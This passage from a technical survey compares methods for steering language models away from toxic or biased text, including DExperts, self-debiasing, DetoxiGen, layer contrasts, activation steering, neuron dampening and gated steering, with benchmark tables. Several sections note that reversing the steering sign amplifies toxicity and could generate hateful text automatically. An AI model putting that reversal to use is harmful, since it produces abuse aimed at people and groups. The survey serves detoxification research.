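| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| DExperts (small) | 0.118 | 38.20 |

If every prompt carried the same risk, a drop from 0.520 to 0.128 would mean the share of toxic continuations fell from about 2.9% to 0.5%.

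The anti-expert accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity. A model trained only on clean comments is barely less toxic than plain GPT-2, while subtracting a toxic model achieves most of the full method's reduction, even when the base model replaces the expert. Leaving out the expert makes the text worse, probably because the subtraction then also removes harmless features of comment writing that the expert, itself trained on comments, would add back.

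Human raters also judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2, but the gap was smaller. Liu and colleagues had three people compare each of 960 pairs of continuations, drawn from 120 prompts. The raters picked DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they picked GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent. A small gap is expected because GPT-2 rarely writes anything toxic after a harmless prompt, and most pairs contain two non-toxic texts.

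The base model can be a much larger one that the user can't download, as long as it has the same vocabulary as the helper models. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada, a small commercial version of GPT-3, through OpenAI's online interface. Although the interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, steering lowered toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. The method slows generation, but the speed is still acceptable. A continuation took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 Large alone, 0.19 with small helper models and 0.33 with large ones.

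The method also needs little data. DExperts matched GeDi with about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the full set, and about three minutes of training on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues present this as a way to build anti-experts for particular notions of harm. The method is harder to apply in languages other than English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls expert steering modular but says a shortage of good multilingual experts is a bottleneck.

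Two groups retested DExperts in 2026, and their results look contradictory. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used the original helper models with GPT-2 Small and generated one continuation per prompt. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that demean minority groups without using slurs, 98.5% of the steered continuations still scored as safe. They had lowered α from 2 to 1.5 because the text was repetitive, and they measured a tenfold slowdown, far larger than the one reported in the original paper.

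*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used ToxiGen but drew 25 continuations per prompt and scored them with Detoxify. DExperts lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL only from 0.54 to 0.48. The drop was larger for Falcon 7B, a 2023 model, from 0.59 to 0.29.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether toxicity is counted per continuation or per prompt. If 1.5% of continuations are toxic and every prompt carries the same risk, about 31% of prompts will produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Different scorers and base models could account for the rest. DExperts suppresses toxicity, but a user who tries a hateful prompt many times will still get some toxic text.

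### Steering sentiment in both directions

Liu and colleagues tested steering in both directions on sentiment, but they report no test of their toxicity models in reverse. They trained one helper model on about 5,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,700 negative ones, then steered GPT-2 Large toward positive text with α = 3.2 and toward negative text with α = −3.2. They classed a prompt as neutral if 12 or 13 of plain GPT-2's 25 continuations were positive, negative if none were, and positive if at least 24 were. The table shows the share of positive continuations.

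| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered toward positive | Steered toward negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.02% | 94.46% | 3.77% |
| Negative | 0.00% | 36.42% | not tested |
| Positive | 99.08% | not tested | 35.99% |

On neutral prompts, the method steers almost equally well toward positive and negative sentiment, and perplexity rises from 29 to 46 in both directions. It works less well on prompts of the opposite sentiment. Steering made 36% of the continuations of negative prompts positive, and 64% of the continuations of positive prompts negative. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse.

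The automatic scores may overstate how well DExperts works, because the classifier that produced them was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the helper models. But human raters also preferred DExperts to plain GPT-2 and three other methods 62% to 78% of the time when the goal was a negative continuation of a positive prompt.

Steering with only an anti-expert worked well against toxicity but largely failed to make text positive. Subtracting a negative model raised the share of positive text to only 60.72% on neutral prompts and 4.43% on negative prompts. Steering away from negative text can produce neutral text, but a developer trying to suppress toxicity only needs the text to be non-toxic, so a model of toxic text can be enough. Amplifying toxicity also requires a model of toxic text, which anyone who runs DExperts as a safety measure already has. Liu and colleagues acknowledge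 that the technique could be used to generate hateful text automatically.

### Self-debiasing: a prompt in place of the anti-expert

A model that can write toxic text on request can serve as its own anti-expert. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, have the base model read the text twice, once as it stands and once after a sentence announcing that it contains, for example, rude or disrespectful language. Words that become more likely after the announcement are suspect. For each word w, the method computes

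Δ(w) = p(w | text) − p(w | announcement + text)

If Δ is zero or positive, the method leaves the word's probability unchanged. If Δ is negative, it multiplies the probability by e^(λΔ), where λ is the control strength. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if a word has a probability of 0.02 without the announcement and 0.06 with it, Δ is −0.04, and the method multiplies the word's probability by 0.67 at λ = 10 and by less than 0.02 at λ = 100.

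Schick and colleagues argue against asking directly for harmless text because the language models of the time handled negation badly. They also point out that people rarely introduce a sentence as "not racist" unless it has something to do with race, so the request would pull every word toward that topic. Contrasting predictions instead leaves the relative probabilities of unsuspicious words unchanged.

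They tested GPT-2 XL on the "challenging" prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection, with one continuation per prompt. The share that Perspective API scored as toxic fell from 61.1% to 45.7% at λ = 10 and to 29.5% at λ = 100. The λ = 10 setting did no better than a plain ban on 403 offensive words, which achieved 44.5%. On a sample of 100 prompts, human annotators found toxicity much less often than Perspective API did, but the relative drop was similar, from 39.0% to 19.7%. They also rated the steered text as slightly more fluent. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 17.5 to 21.4, because the method often penalises harmless words too.

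Since the method needs only a description, it can also target bias. Schick and colleagues tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in missing words and don't write continuations. They used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs for which a model gives a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and 50% is ideal. The method lowered RoBERTa's score from 65.5% to 58.8% and the scores of two BERT models by 3 to 4 points.

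For stereotypes about sexual orientation, all three models got worse, with BERT-base's score rising from 67.9% to 77.4%. Schick and colleagues suggest that both sentences in such a pair can be discriminatory, in which case the method penalises both and the comparison is not very informative. Some categories contain only a few dozen pairs, so chance may also have contributed.

The approach depends on the model recognising the attribute described. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text had attributes such as toxicity or threats, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, GPT-2 XL was right 72.7% of the time, and the largest model they tried, with 11 billion parameters, reached 87.3%. The model must also read the text again at each step for every additional attribute. Schick and colleagues warn against using self-debiasing as the only safeguard in a real application.

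### DetoxiGen: a toxic model made from a hundred vectors

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the written announcement with a trained one. Its method, DetoxiGen, places 100 artificial tokens in front of the text and trains only their embeddings until the model predicts toxic comments well. For GPT-2 Large, this adds 128,000 parameters to the original 774 million. The same copy of the model can make toxic predictions with these tokens and ordinary predictions without them.

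DetoxiGen subtracts probabilities where DExperts subtracts logits:

P̃ = P + α(P − P⁻)

Here P⁻ is the toxic version's prediction. The method sets negative results to zero, caps the rest at 1 and rescales. At α = 5, which Niu and colleagues chose, a token's probability drops to zero if the toxic version gives it at least 1.2 times the probability that the base model does. DExperts, by contrast, can make a token very unlikely but can't reduce its probability to zero.

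DetoxiGen reached a toxicity probability of 0.115 on GPT-2 Large with a perplexity of 27.54, apparently beating DExperts on both, but the toxicity comparison is shaky because the baselines differ. Niu and colleagues list figures for the competing methods that exactly match those in the DExperts paper, including 0.520 for unsteered GPT-2 Large. In their own test on 1,000 prompts, the unsteered model scored only 0.400. Relative to these baselines, DetoxiGen reduced toxicity probability by 71% and DExperts by 75%. DetoxiGen's advantage in fluency is more believable, since it raised perplexity by about 10%, compared with 27% for DExperts.

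It also worked on newer models. Toxicity probability fell from 0.285 to 0.104 for Llama-2 7B and from 0.276 to 0.157 for Llama-2 70B.

DetoxiGen works badly with small guides. GPT-2 XL scored 0.124 when steered by a toxic version of itself and 0.230 when steered by a toxic version of GPT-2 Small (lower is better). Small helper models worked fine in DExperts, probably because it compares two models of equal size, so the quirks of a small model cancel out, while DetoxiGen compares the guide with the base model and so treats every difference between a small model and a large one as a sign of toxicity.

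Niu and colleagues point out that flipping the sign of the correction would steer toward the trained style, but they report no experiment that tests this.

### DSCD: contrasting the layers of one model

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into next-token probabilities. The same conversion also works on the output of an earlier layer. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find a contrast within a single model, without needing a toxic version of it.

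They pick three layers. The "toxic layer" T is the one whose activations differ most between a safe and an unsafe answer. The "safety layer" S is the one whose predictions differ most from those of T, and the "hallucination layer" H is the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. The method combines the three predictions into q_H − q_S + q_T and scores each candidate token by

log[q_E / (q_H − q_S + q_T)]

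where q_E is the final layer's prediction. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability can compete. A faster version fixes the toxic layer in advance, which keeps the average extra running time for models with 7 billion parameters at about 2%.

The procedure does not establish that the layers play the roles their names suggest. In Llama-2, the "hallucination layer" was usually the embedding layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, so its predictions would differ from the final ones even if it had nothing to do with hallucination.

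Dong and colleagues tested instruction-trained assistants on SafeEdit, a set of adversarial requests for unsafe answers. Llama-2 7B Chat gave safe answers 57.52% of the time on average, and DSCD raised this to 65.93%. A small classifier judged the answers, and Dong and colleagues concede that it reacts to particular words rather than to the answer's meaning. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rate rose only from 42.86% to 45.72%. The percentages in the GPT-4o test are consistent with samples of about 35 answers per category without DSCD and 49 with it, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

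They also tried a reversed version of DSCD. For one prompt and one swear word, DSCD cut the probability of the word by 48.7% on average across several models, and the reversed version raised it by 11.2%. On SafeEdit, reversal lowered the rate of safe answers by only about one point, to 56.48%. The layer contrast seems to be much weaker at amplifying toxicity than at suppressing it, though the evidence is thin because the first test used one prompt and the second used one model.

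### Soft contrastive decoding: cleaning the training data

Shao and colleagues apply steering earlier, to a model's training text. They have Qwen2.5-3B, a small 2024 model from Alibaba, rewrite hateful statements in harmless words while keeping the meaning. An even smaller model, trained on the hateful originals, acts as the anti-expert during rewriting. They then train other models on the rewritten text, so that those models need no steering when people use them.

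Their method, soft contrastive decoding, chooses its own control strength for every token. It measures the distance δ between the predictions of the two models and computes

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

This is 0 when the models agree, 0.41 at δ = 1, and always below 1. The value determines how many tokens the method penalises and how much it subtracts from their logits. The method starts with the tokens the toxic model favours most over the rewriting model. It leaves tokens it doesn't penalise unchanged, which helps to preserve the meaning. The system produces several rewrites at different temperatures and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

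On ToxiGen prompts, the models trained on rewritten text were far less toxic than the originals.

| Model | Toxicity probability, before | Toxicity probability, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.18 | 17.53 | 21.45 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 7.46 | 18.42 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 16.67 | 22.87 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 10.72 | 24.96 |

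The abstract's smaller drop for GPT-2 XL, from 0.42 to 0.18, is measured from the score of the best competing methods. The benefit extended to statements about disability, which the rewritten training text didn't cover. On these statements, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

Detoxification also made the models' output less varied. The share of distinct three-word sequences in GPT-2 XL's output fell from 0.46 to 0.22, and Shao and colleagues warn that strong detoxification can make text conservative and formulaic. Formulaic politeness would itself get a low toxicity score. The scores may also make the models look somewhat better than they are, because Detoxify both helped to choose the rewrites and graded the finished models.

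Soft contrastive decoding matters most when the rewriting model is fairly small. In a comparison with one rewrite per statement, GPT-2 XL scored 0.48 after training on text rewritten with the prompt alone and 0.26 when the rewriting also used soft contrastive decoding. When a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, adding the contrast made almost no difference.

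## Steering through a model's internal activations

Activation steering changes the internal activations from which a model computes its predictions, whereas DExperts and DetoxiGen correct the predictions themselves. In its simplest form, it needs only a single vector, which a developer can compute from a few dozen to a few hundred example texts. Adding the vector to the activations takes almost no extra time. Because the method requires access to the activations, only the model's provider or someone running an open-weight model can use it.

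### Making and applying a steering vector

The developer picks a layer of the model, runs a set of toxic texts and a set of non-toxic texts through it, and records the activations at that layer, usually at the last token or averaged over all tokens. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = μ(toxic) − μ(non-toxic)

During generation, the software replaces the activations h at that layer with

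h + α·v

at every token. A negative α suppresses toxicity and a positive α amplifies it. Many papers subtract the other way round, so that adding their vector suppresses toxicity.

This invented example uses activations with two entries to show the arithmetic, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. Suppose toxic texts average (3, 1) and non-toxic texts average (1, 2), so v = (2, −1). Partway through a heated reply, the activations are (2.5, 1.8). The last column of the table gives their position along v, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, which puts the toxic average at 2.5 and the non-toxic average at −2.5.

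| α | Steered activations | Position along v |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | (3.5, 1.3) | 3.2 |
| 0 | (2.5, 1.8) | 0.7 |
| −0.5 | (1.5, 2.3) | −1.8 |
| −1 | (0.5, 2.8) | −4.3 |
| −4 | (−5.5, 5.8) | −19.3 |

At α = −0.5 the activations resemble those of ordinary non-toxic text. At α = −4 they resemble nothing in either set.

The last step of the model's computation shows why a direction can represent an attribute. Each token i has its own vector wᵢ, and its logit is the dot product wᵢ · h. Steering the final layer changes the logit by α(wᵢ · v), ignoring a rescaling step that real models include. If an insult has the vector (1, −0.5), then wᵢ · v is 2.5, and α = −0.5 lowers its logit by 1.25. The logit of a token with the vector (−0.5, 1) rises by 1.0, and that of a token with (0.5, 1) does not change. Steering an earlier layer has a less predictable effect because all the later layers process the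 change.

Whether toxicity lies along a direction is an empirical question. The general idea that concepts correspond to directions, known as the linear representation hypothesis, goes back to the finding that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" points roughly the same way as other male–female differences. In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for a toxic direction in GPT-2 Large by training a linear classifier on each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads in the upper layers separated toxic from non-toxic text well, but others did hardly better than chance, so the choice of where to steer matters.

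Too large a multiplier makes the text incoherent. When α is extreme, αv is much larger than h. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size between layers, so the next layer then receives almost the same input whatever the text is about, and the context has almost no influence on the next token. Even at much smaller values of α, the later layers receive combinations of values that never occurred in training. The vector also contains every accidental difference between the two sets of texts, such as topic or length, and α magnifies those too.

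Steering too strongly can weaken the attribute it is meant to strengthen. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) steered Gemma 2 2B toward everyday concepts such as football. At the best strength, the concept appeared in a median of 87% of sentences. At higher strengths, perplexity rose quickly and the concept appeared less often.

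Studies of activation steering use different toxicity scorers, so their figures can't be compared with each other. Rodríguez and colleagues scored the same unsteered output from Gemma 2 2B in two ways. A classifier based on the RoBERTa language model marked 4.17% of it as toxic, while Llama 3 8B Instruct, used as a judge, marked 13.42%. Their main method reduced toxicity 7.5-fold according to the classifier but only about 3.2-fold according to the judge.

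### Toxification reversal and DeStein

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, compute a new vector for every token. Their method resembles Schick and colleagues' self-debiasing but contrasts activations instead of word probabilities. The model processes two copies of the text, one after a prefix introducing toxic content and one after a prefix introducing polite content. The difference between their activations at each attention head is the "toxification direction". The model then processes the text without a prefix, and the method subtracts this direction from each head's output, subtracting more where the two prefixes produced a larger difference. It then rescales each output to its original length to guard against the swamping that a large α causes.

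On non-toxic prompts, toxification reversal lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 38.2% to 17.5%, while perplexity rose from 11.29 to 13.14. On toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 84.2% to 62.5%. Leong and colleagues measured toxicity with a DeBERTa classifier they had trained themselves. DExperts did better on both measures on non-toxic prompts, with a toxicity probability of 10.0% and a perplexity of 12.55. Leong and colleagues suspect that the 10.0% figure understates DExperts' toxicity, because its helper models may have learned patterns similar to the classifier's. Their human raters did judge toxification reversal less toxic in 18.8% of comparisons and DExperts less toxic in 9.4%, with ties in the rest. But the comparison covered only 50 samples and the raters agreed with each other only moderately, so the suspicion is plausible but unproven.

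Most of the effect came from the middle and upper layers. Leaving out the corrections in roughly the lower half of the network made little difference. For one prompt about a physical threat, the unsteered model's intermediate predictions gave nearly all the probability to a set of violent or offensive verbs by layer 24 of 36, and its final prediction still gave them over 20%. With steering, their probability fell to almost zero from about layer 16.

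The method can only remove forms of abuse that the model associates with the words in the prefix, because the toxification direction won't include any others.

Li and colleagues' method, DeStein, computes its steering vectors once, in advance. Li and colleagues generate 10,000 unprompted texts with GPT-2 Large and keep the 500 that Perspective API scores as most toxic. GPT-4 then rewrites each text politely with the same meaning, so that the two versions differ as little as possible except in toxicity. The researchers discard pairs whose versions differ too much in likelihood, then average the difference in activations between the two versions at each attention head. During generation, they add each head's vector to its activations, weighted by how accurately a linear classifier for that head tells toxic from non-toxic text.

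They also reran toxification reversal and DExperts, with Perspective API as the scorer for all methods.

| Model | Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Unsteered | 0.567 | 27.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | Toxification reversal | 0.235 | 40.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | DExperts | 0.089 | 74.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | DeStein | 0.061 | 37.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | Unsteered | 0.550 | 17.7 |
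| Llama-2 7B | Toxification reversal | 0.318 | 84.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | DeStein | 0.170 | 29.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | Unsteered | 0.560 | 17.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | DeStein | 0.190 | 20.3 |

Toxification reversal transferred badly to Llama-2 7B, where perplexity more than quadrupled. DeStein transferred better and was faster. It added 14% to generation time on GPT-2 Large, compared with 73% for toxification reversal and 246% for DExperts. The perplexity of 74.4 for DExperts is more than twice what Liu and colleagues measured, so its apparent weakness in fluency may be partly due to the experimental set-up.

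Li and colleagues also tested Llama-2 13B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. DeStein lowered the model's accuracy from 55.7% to 53.0%. A light form of fine-tuning on clean text lowered accuracy by the same amount but reduced toxicity far less, leaving toxicity probability at 0.440.

DeStein's main benefit seems to come from building the vector out of the model's own toxic writing. In a small test on 100 prompts, taking the pairs from an existing dataset instead raised toxicity probability from 0.04 to 0.19. Replacing the rewritten pairs with unmatched texts raised it only to 0.07, and dropping the head-by-head weights left it at 0.04. When Li and colleagues varied the multiplier, GPT-2 Large's fluency collapsed only after the toxicity score had fallen to 0.030.

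### Turning down neurons

Adding a vector moves every entry of the activations by a fixed amount. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, instead turn down individual neurons (single entries) that respond to toxic text. They run 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments through the model and treat each neuron as a toxicity detector. Its quality is its AUROC, the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random toxic comment than to a random non-toxic one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Their method, AurA, multiplies the output of every neuron above 0.5 by

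1 − 2 · (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half of its output, and one that detects perfectly keeps none. The method has no strength setting to tune. A developer can also build the multipliers permanently into the model's parameters, which avoids extra computation when the model runs, but it means editing the model itself.

Suau and colleagues scored the output with the RoBERTa classifier. AurA lowered the toxicity score of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, from 0.380 to 0.173 and raised its perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96. For Falcon-7B, toxicity fell from 0.382 to 0.180 and perplexity rose from 9.00 to 9.52. Perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences, so it shows damage to ordinary language modelling rather than the fluency of the generated text. Human annotators found AurA's continuations about half as toxic as the originals.

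Neurons must be turned down gently when so many are involved. Silencing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 in MPT-7B, another 2023 model, raised perplexity above 1,000, while AurA raised it by 0.34. Turning down random neurons worsened perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, good evidence that the selected neurons contribute to toxic output. But silencing only a carefully chosen number of neurons worked better than AurA on Mistral-7B, reaching 0.103 at a slightly lower perplexity. The same approach did little for most of the other models, and on Llama-2 it lowered accuracy on common-sense questions by about four points. AurA has the advantage of working reasonably well on all the models without a search for the right number of neurons.

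AurA also halved toxicity on average when a hostile instruction pushed Falcon-7B-Instruct toward toxic text. It failed against some instructions to be unethical or foolish, probably because the comments used to pick the neurons contain rudeness but not necessarily those traits.

### Moving whole distributions, and correcting across layers

Rodríguez and colleagues start from a weakness of the constant shift. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 4 on toxic text, with a standard deviation of 2, and 1 on non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the difference in means, 3, turns an activation of 8 into 5, which is eight standard deviations above the non-toxic mean. The model would almost never produce that value on non-toxic text. Multiplying by 0.25 instead turns 8 into 2, which is two standard deviations above the non-toxic mean, the same number of standard deviations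 as 8 is above the toxic mean.

Their method, linear activation transport, finds such a rule for each neuron. It sorts the recorded toxic and non-toxic activations, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and fits a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β. The output is then

(1 − λ)·a + λ·T(a)

where λ runs from 0 (no steering) to 1 (the full move to the non-toxic distribution). Because λ has a natural upper end, it needs much less tuning than α. When suppressing toxicity, the method also leaves an activation alone if it falls outside the range seen in the toxic examples, where the fitted line would be a guess.

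Toxicity, as measured by the RoBERTa scorer, fell from 4.17% to 0.56% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% for Llama 3 8B. Wikipedia perplexity rose from 13.98 to 14.79 for Gemma and from 9.06 to 9.56 for Llama, and MMLU accuracy fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama. A plain shift by the difference in means reduced toxicity about as much, to 0.54% for Gemma and 1.38% for Llama. Matching the spread therefore made no visible difference to toxicity, although the idea is sound in theory.

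What did help was the order of work. Steering one layer changes what the next layer receives, so Rodríguez and colleagues fit the first layer, run the examples through the steered layer, fit the next one, and continue upward. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, reran the plain shift with and without this procedure and added a method of their own. They borrow from control engineering. A heater whose power depends only on the current gap to the target temperature settles slightly below the target, because at the target it would switch off. Nguyen and colleagues show mathematically that ordinary steering leaves a similar residue. They therefore compute the vector for layer k as

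u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·Σ r(j) + K_d·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

where r(k) is the non-toxic average minus the toxic average at layer k, given the steering already applied below it, and the sum runs over all earlier layers. The first term is ordinary steering. The second accumulates whatever gap the earlier layers failed to close, and the third damps the overshoot that this accumulation can cause. Engineers call this a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller. The feedback runs from layer to layer while the developer prepares the vectors on example texts, so the vectors don't respond to what a user later types.

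The table shows Nguyen and colleagues' results with the RoBERTa scorer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU | Llama 3 8B: toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| AurA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 53.0% | 1.90% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
| Mean shift, all layers at once | 1.12% | 14.53 | 51.7% | 1.78% | 9.36 | 64.4% |
| Mean shift, layer by layer | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8% | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2% |
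| Linear transport, layer by layer | 1.00% | 14.98 | 51.5% | 1.68% | 9.48 | 64.5% |
| PID | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3% | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

PID scores best on toxicity, including under the Llama 3 judge, where toxicity falls from 13.42% to 2.90% for Gemma and from 15.00% to 4.36% for Llama. But its lead over the layer-by-layer mean shift is small compared with the variation between runs (0.51 ± 0.21 versus 0.68 ± 0.21 on Gemma). Linear transport also scored noticeably worse here than in Rodríguez and colleagues' own test, so differences of half a percentage point between these methods probably don't mean much.

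### Sparse-autoencoder features

The difference between average activations on toxic and non-toxic texts captures toxicity along with everything else that separates the two sets. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second, smaller network, might isolate toxicity better. For each token, it expresses the model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a fixed set of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. Subtracting a feature's direction from the activations is ordinary activation steering with a more specific vector.

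Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, looked for toxic features by feeding in a list of offensive terms, noting which features were active most often, and checking published descriptions of those features by hand. They tested GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B on the 1,199 "challenging" prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection and scored toxicity with Detoxify. Setting the toxic features to zero lowered the average toxicity score by about 0.14 for GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 for Gemma. Subtracting the direction of a single feature at every token lowered the scores further, to nearly zero for GPT-2 Small and to 0.11 for Gemma at the highest strength.

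GPT-2 Small's toxicity was near zero at a steering strength of 2.0, but this result is useless in practice because GPT-4o-mini, which rated the fluency of 250 samples, judged nearly all of them incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma stayed about as fluent as it was without steering. Goyal and colleagues could not determine whether Gemma's larger size or the different design of its autoencoder explains this.

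The collapse didn't show up in standard benchmarks. Even at the highest steering strength, accuracy on seven language tasks stayed roughly level for both models, and GPT-2 Small's largest drop on any task was about 6%. In such tests, a model mostly chooses between given answers, which it can do even if it can't write a coherent sentence. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a steered model still writes well.

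A finer dictionary of features made steering worse. Gemma's toxicity scores were 0.062 higher on average with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000. This was because a broad toxic feature had split into several narrow ones, and subtracting one left the others active. Subtracting them together removed most of the increase. Goyal and colleagues also asked the instruction-trained version of Gemma about offensive words. It could still explain where a swear word comes from or why slurs do harm, but some of the words themselves were censored or garbled.

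### Steering only when the context calls for it

A constant vector acts on every token, even in a recipe or a tax form, where there is nothing to suppress. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) show how this can damage harmless text, using bananas as a stand-in for toxic content. They steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. The model continued with talk of programming code when steered with a constant vector, but continued the fairy tale when steered with DSAS, their conditional method, first released in December 2025.

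DSAS adds a gate g to each steered layer, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the steering separately for every token:

h + g(h)·α·v

The gate is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train it to distinguish the activations of 32 toxic sentences from those of 32 harmless ones. If the gate gives a token a 5% chance of being toxic, that token receives 5% of the push. The gate also works with other steering methods, including transport maps.

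They tested it on prompts that other researchers had engineered to draw out toxic text, again using the RoBERTa scorer. For each method, they report the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. Of the three rival conditional methods, CAST switches steering fully on or off, MERA scales it by the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation designed to leave harmless inputs unchanged.

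| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B: toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.39% | 10.66 | 74.2% | 18.53% | 14.81 | 53.1% |
| Mean-difference vector | 14.19% | 11.12 | 73.1% | 4.51% | 15.52 | 51.8% |
| Same vector with DSAS | 9.79% | 11.02 | 73.0% | 3.48% | 14.78 | 51.8% |
| CAST | 11.13% | 11.12 | 74.3% | 14.07% | 14.83 | 53.1% |
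| MERA | 15.28% | 11.00 | 72.1% | 4.61% | 14.87 | 52.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 16.32% | 11.08 | 72.7% | 6.89% | 15.33 | 52.9% |

DSAS improved on the plain vector for both models, because leaving harmless tokens alone allows stronger steering on the others. Not every conditional method did better than the plain vector. MERA and AlphaSteer did slightly worse on both models, and CAST did well on Qwen but poorly on Gemma. DSAS also depends on a linear boundary between toxic and harmless activations. When its classifier can't find one, the classifier's output stays around 0.5 and DSAS becomes ordinary steering at about half strength.

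Once the gate opens, DSAS steers every neuron. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) adds two conditions for each neuron. The first is fixed in advance and excludes neurons whose AUROC is too close to 0.5 to reliably indicate toxicity. The second applies at every token. GAPS models the neuron's toxic and non-toxic activations as two bell curves and steers the neuron only if its current value is more probable under the toxic curve.

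In the two-entry example, take the activations to be (2.5, 1.8) and every standard deviation to be 1. The first neuron then has a 73% chance of being in its toxic state, and the second has a 43% chance. At α = −0.5, GAPS would move the first activation from 2.5 to 1.5 and leave the second at 1.8. Ordinary steering would also move the second to 2.3, further from its toxic average, even though it was already on the harmless side.

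Fereidouni and colleagues added these conditions to CAST and DSAS and applied the same limits on perplexity and MMLU. Toxicity is the share of continuations that the RoBERTa scorer marked toxic, and MMLU is the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B: toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU | Qwen3 1.7B: toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
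| Unsteered | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 | 6.42% | 13.43 | 0.539 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 15.88 | 0.570 | 3.56% | 14.00 | 0.550 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 15.70 | 0.569 | 2.12% | 14.02 | 0.546 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 | 4.06% | 13.80 | 0.545 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 | 2.32% | 14.07 | 0.538 |

The improvement appears in all four pairings, and most of it comes from the token-by-token condition. On Qwen3 with DSAS, that condition alone reached 1.86%, better than both conditions together. The 0.48% for Gemma is the best result from a range of steering strengths, which favours lucky settings, so a fresh test would probably give a somewhat higher figure. Even 0.48% would correspond to a toxicity probability of about 11% if all prompts were equally risky, down from about 81% without steering.

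## Steering how a model portrays social groups

A steering method can reduce toxicity by improving one text at a time. Bias is harder to reduce because it is a difference between many texts about one group and many about another.

Methods such as FUDGE and RAD can score every candidate token for toxicity because a toxicity classifier can score an unfinished sentence. This doesn't work for bias, which is a difference in how the model portrays groups and so can't be measured from a single token or sentence.

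Steering that makes negative portrayals rarer for every group can still leave the groups unequal. Suppose a model writes negatively about group A in 40% of texts and about group B in 20%. Halving both rates to 20% and 10% narrows the gap, but group A is still portrayed negatively twice as often. To treat the groups equally, steering has to act more strongly on texts about group A or stop the model from using group membership at all. Detoxification can widen the gap if the toxicity scorer misclassifies harmless mentions of a group as abuse.

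### Steering regard in both directions

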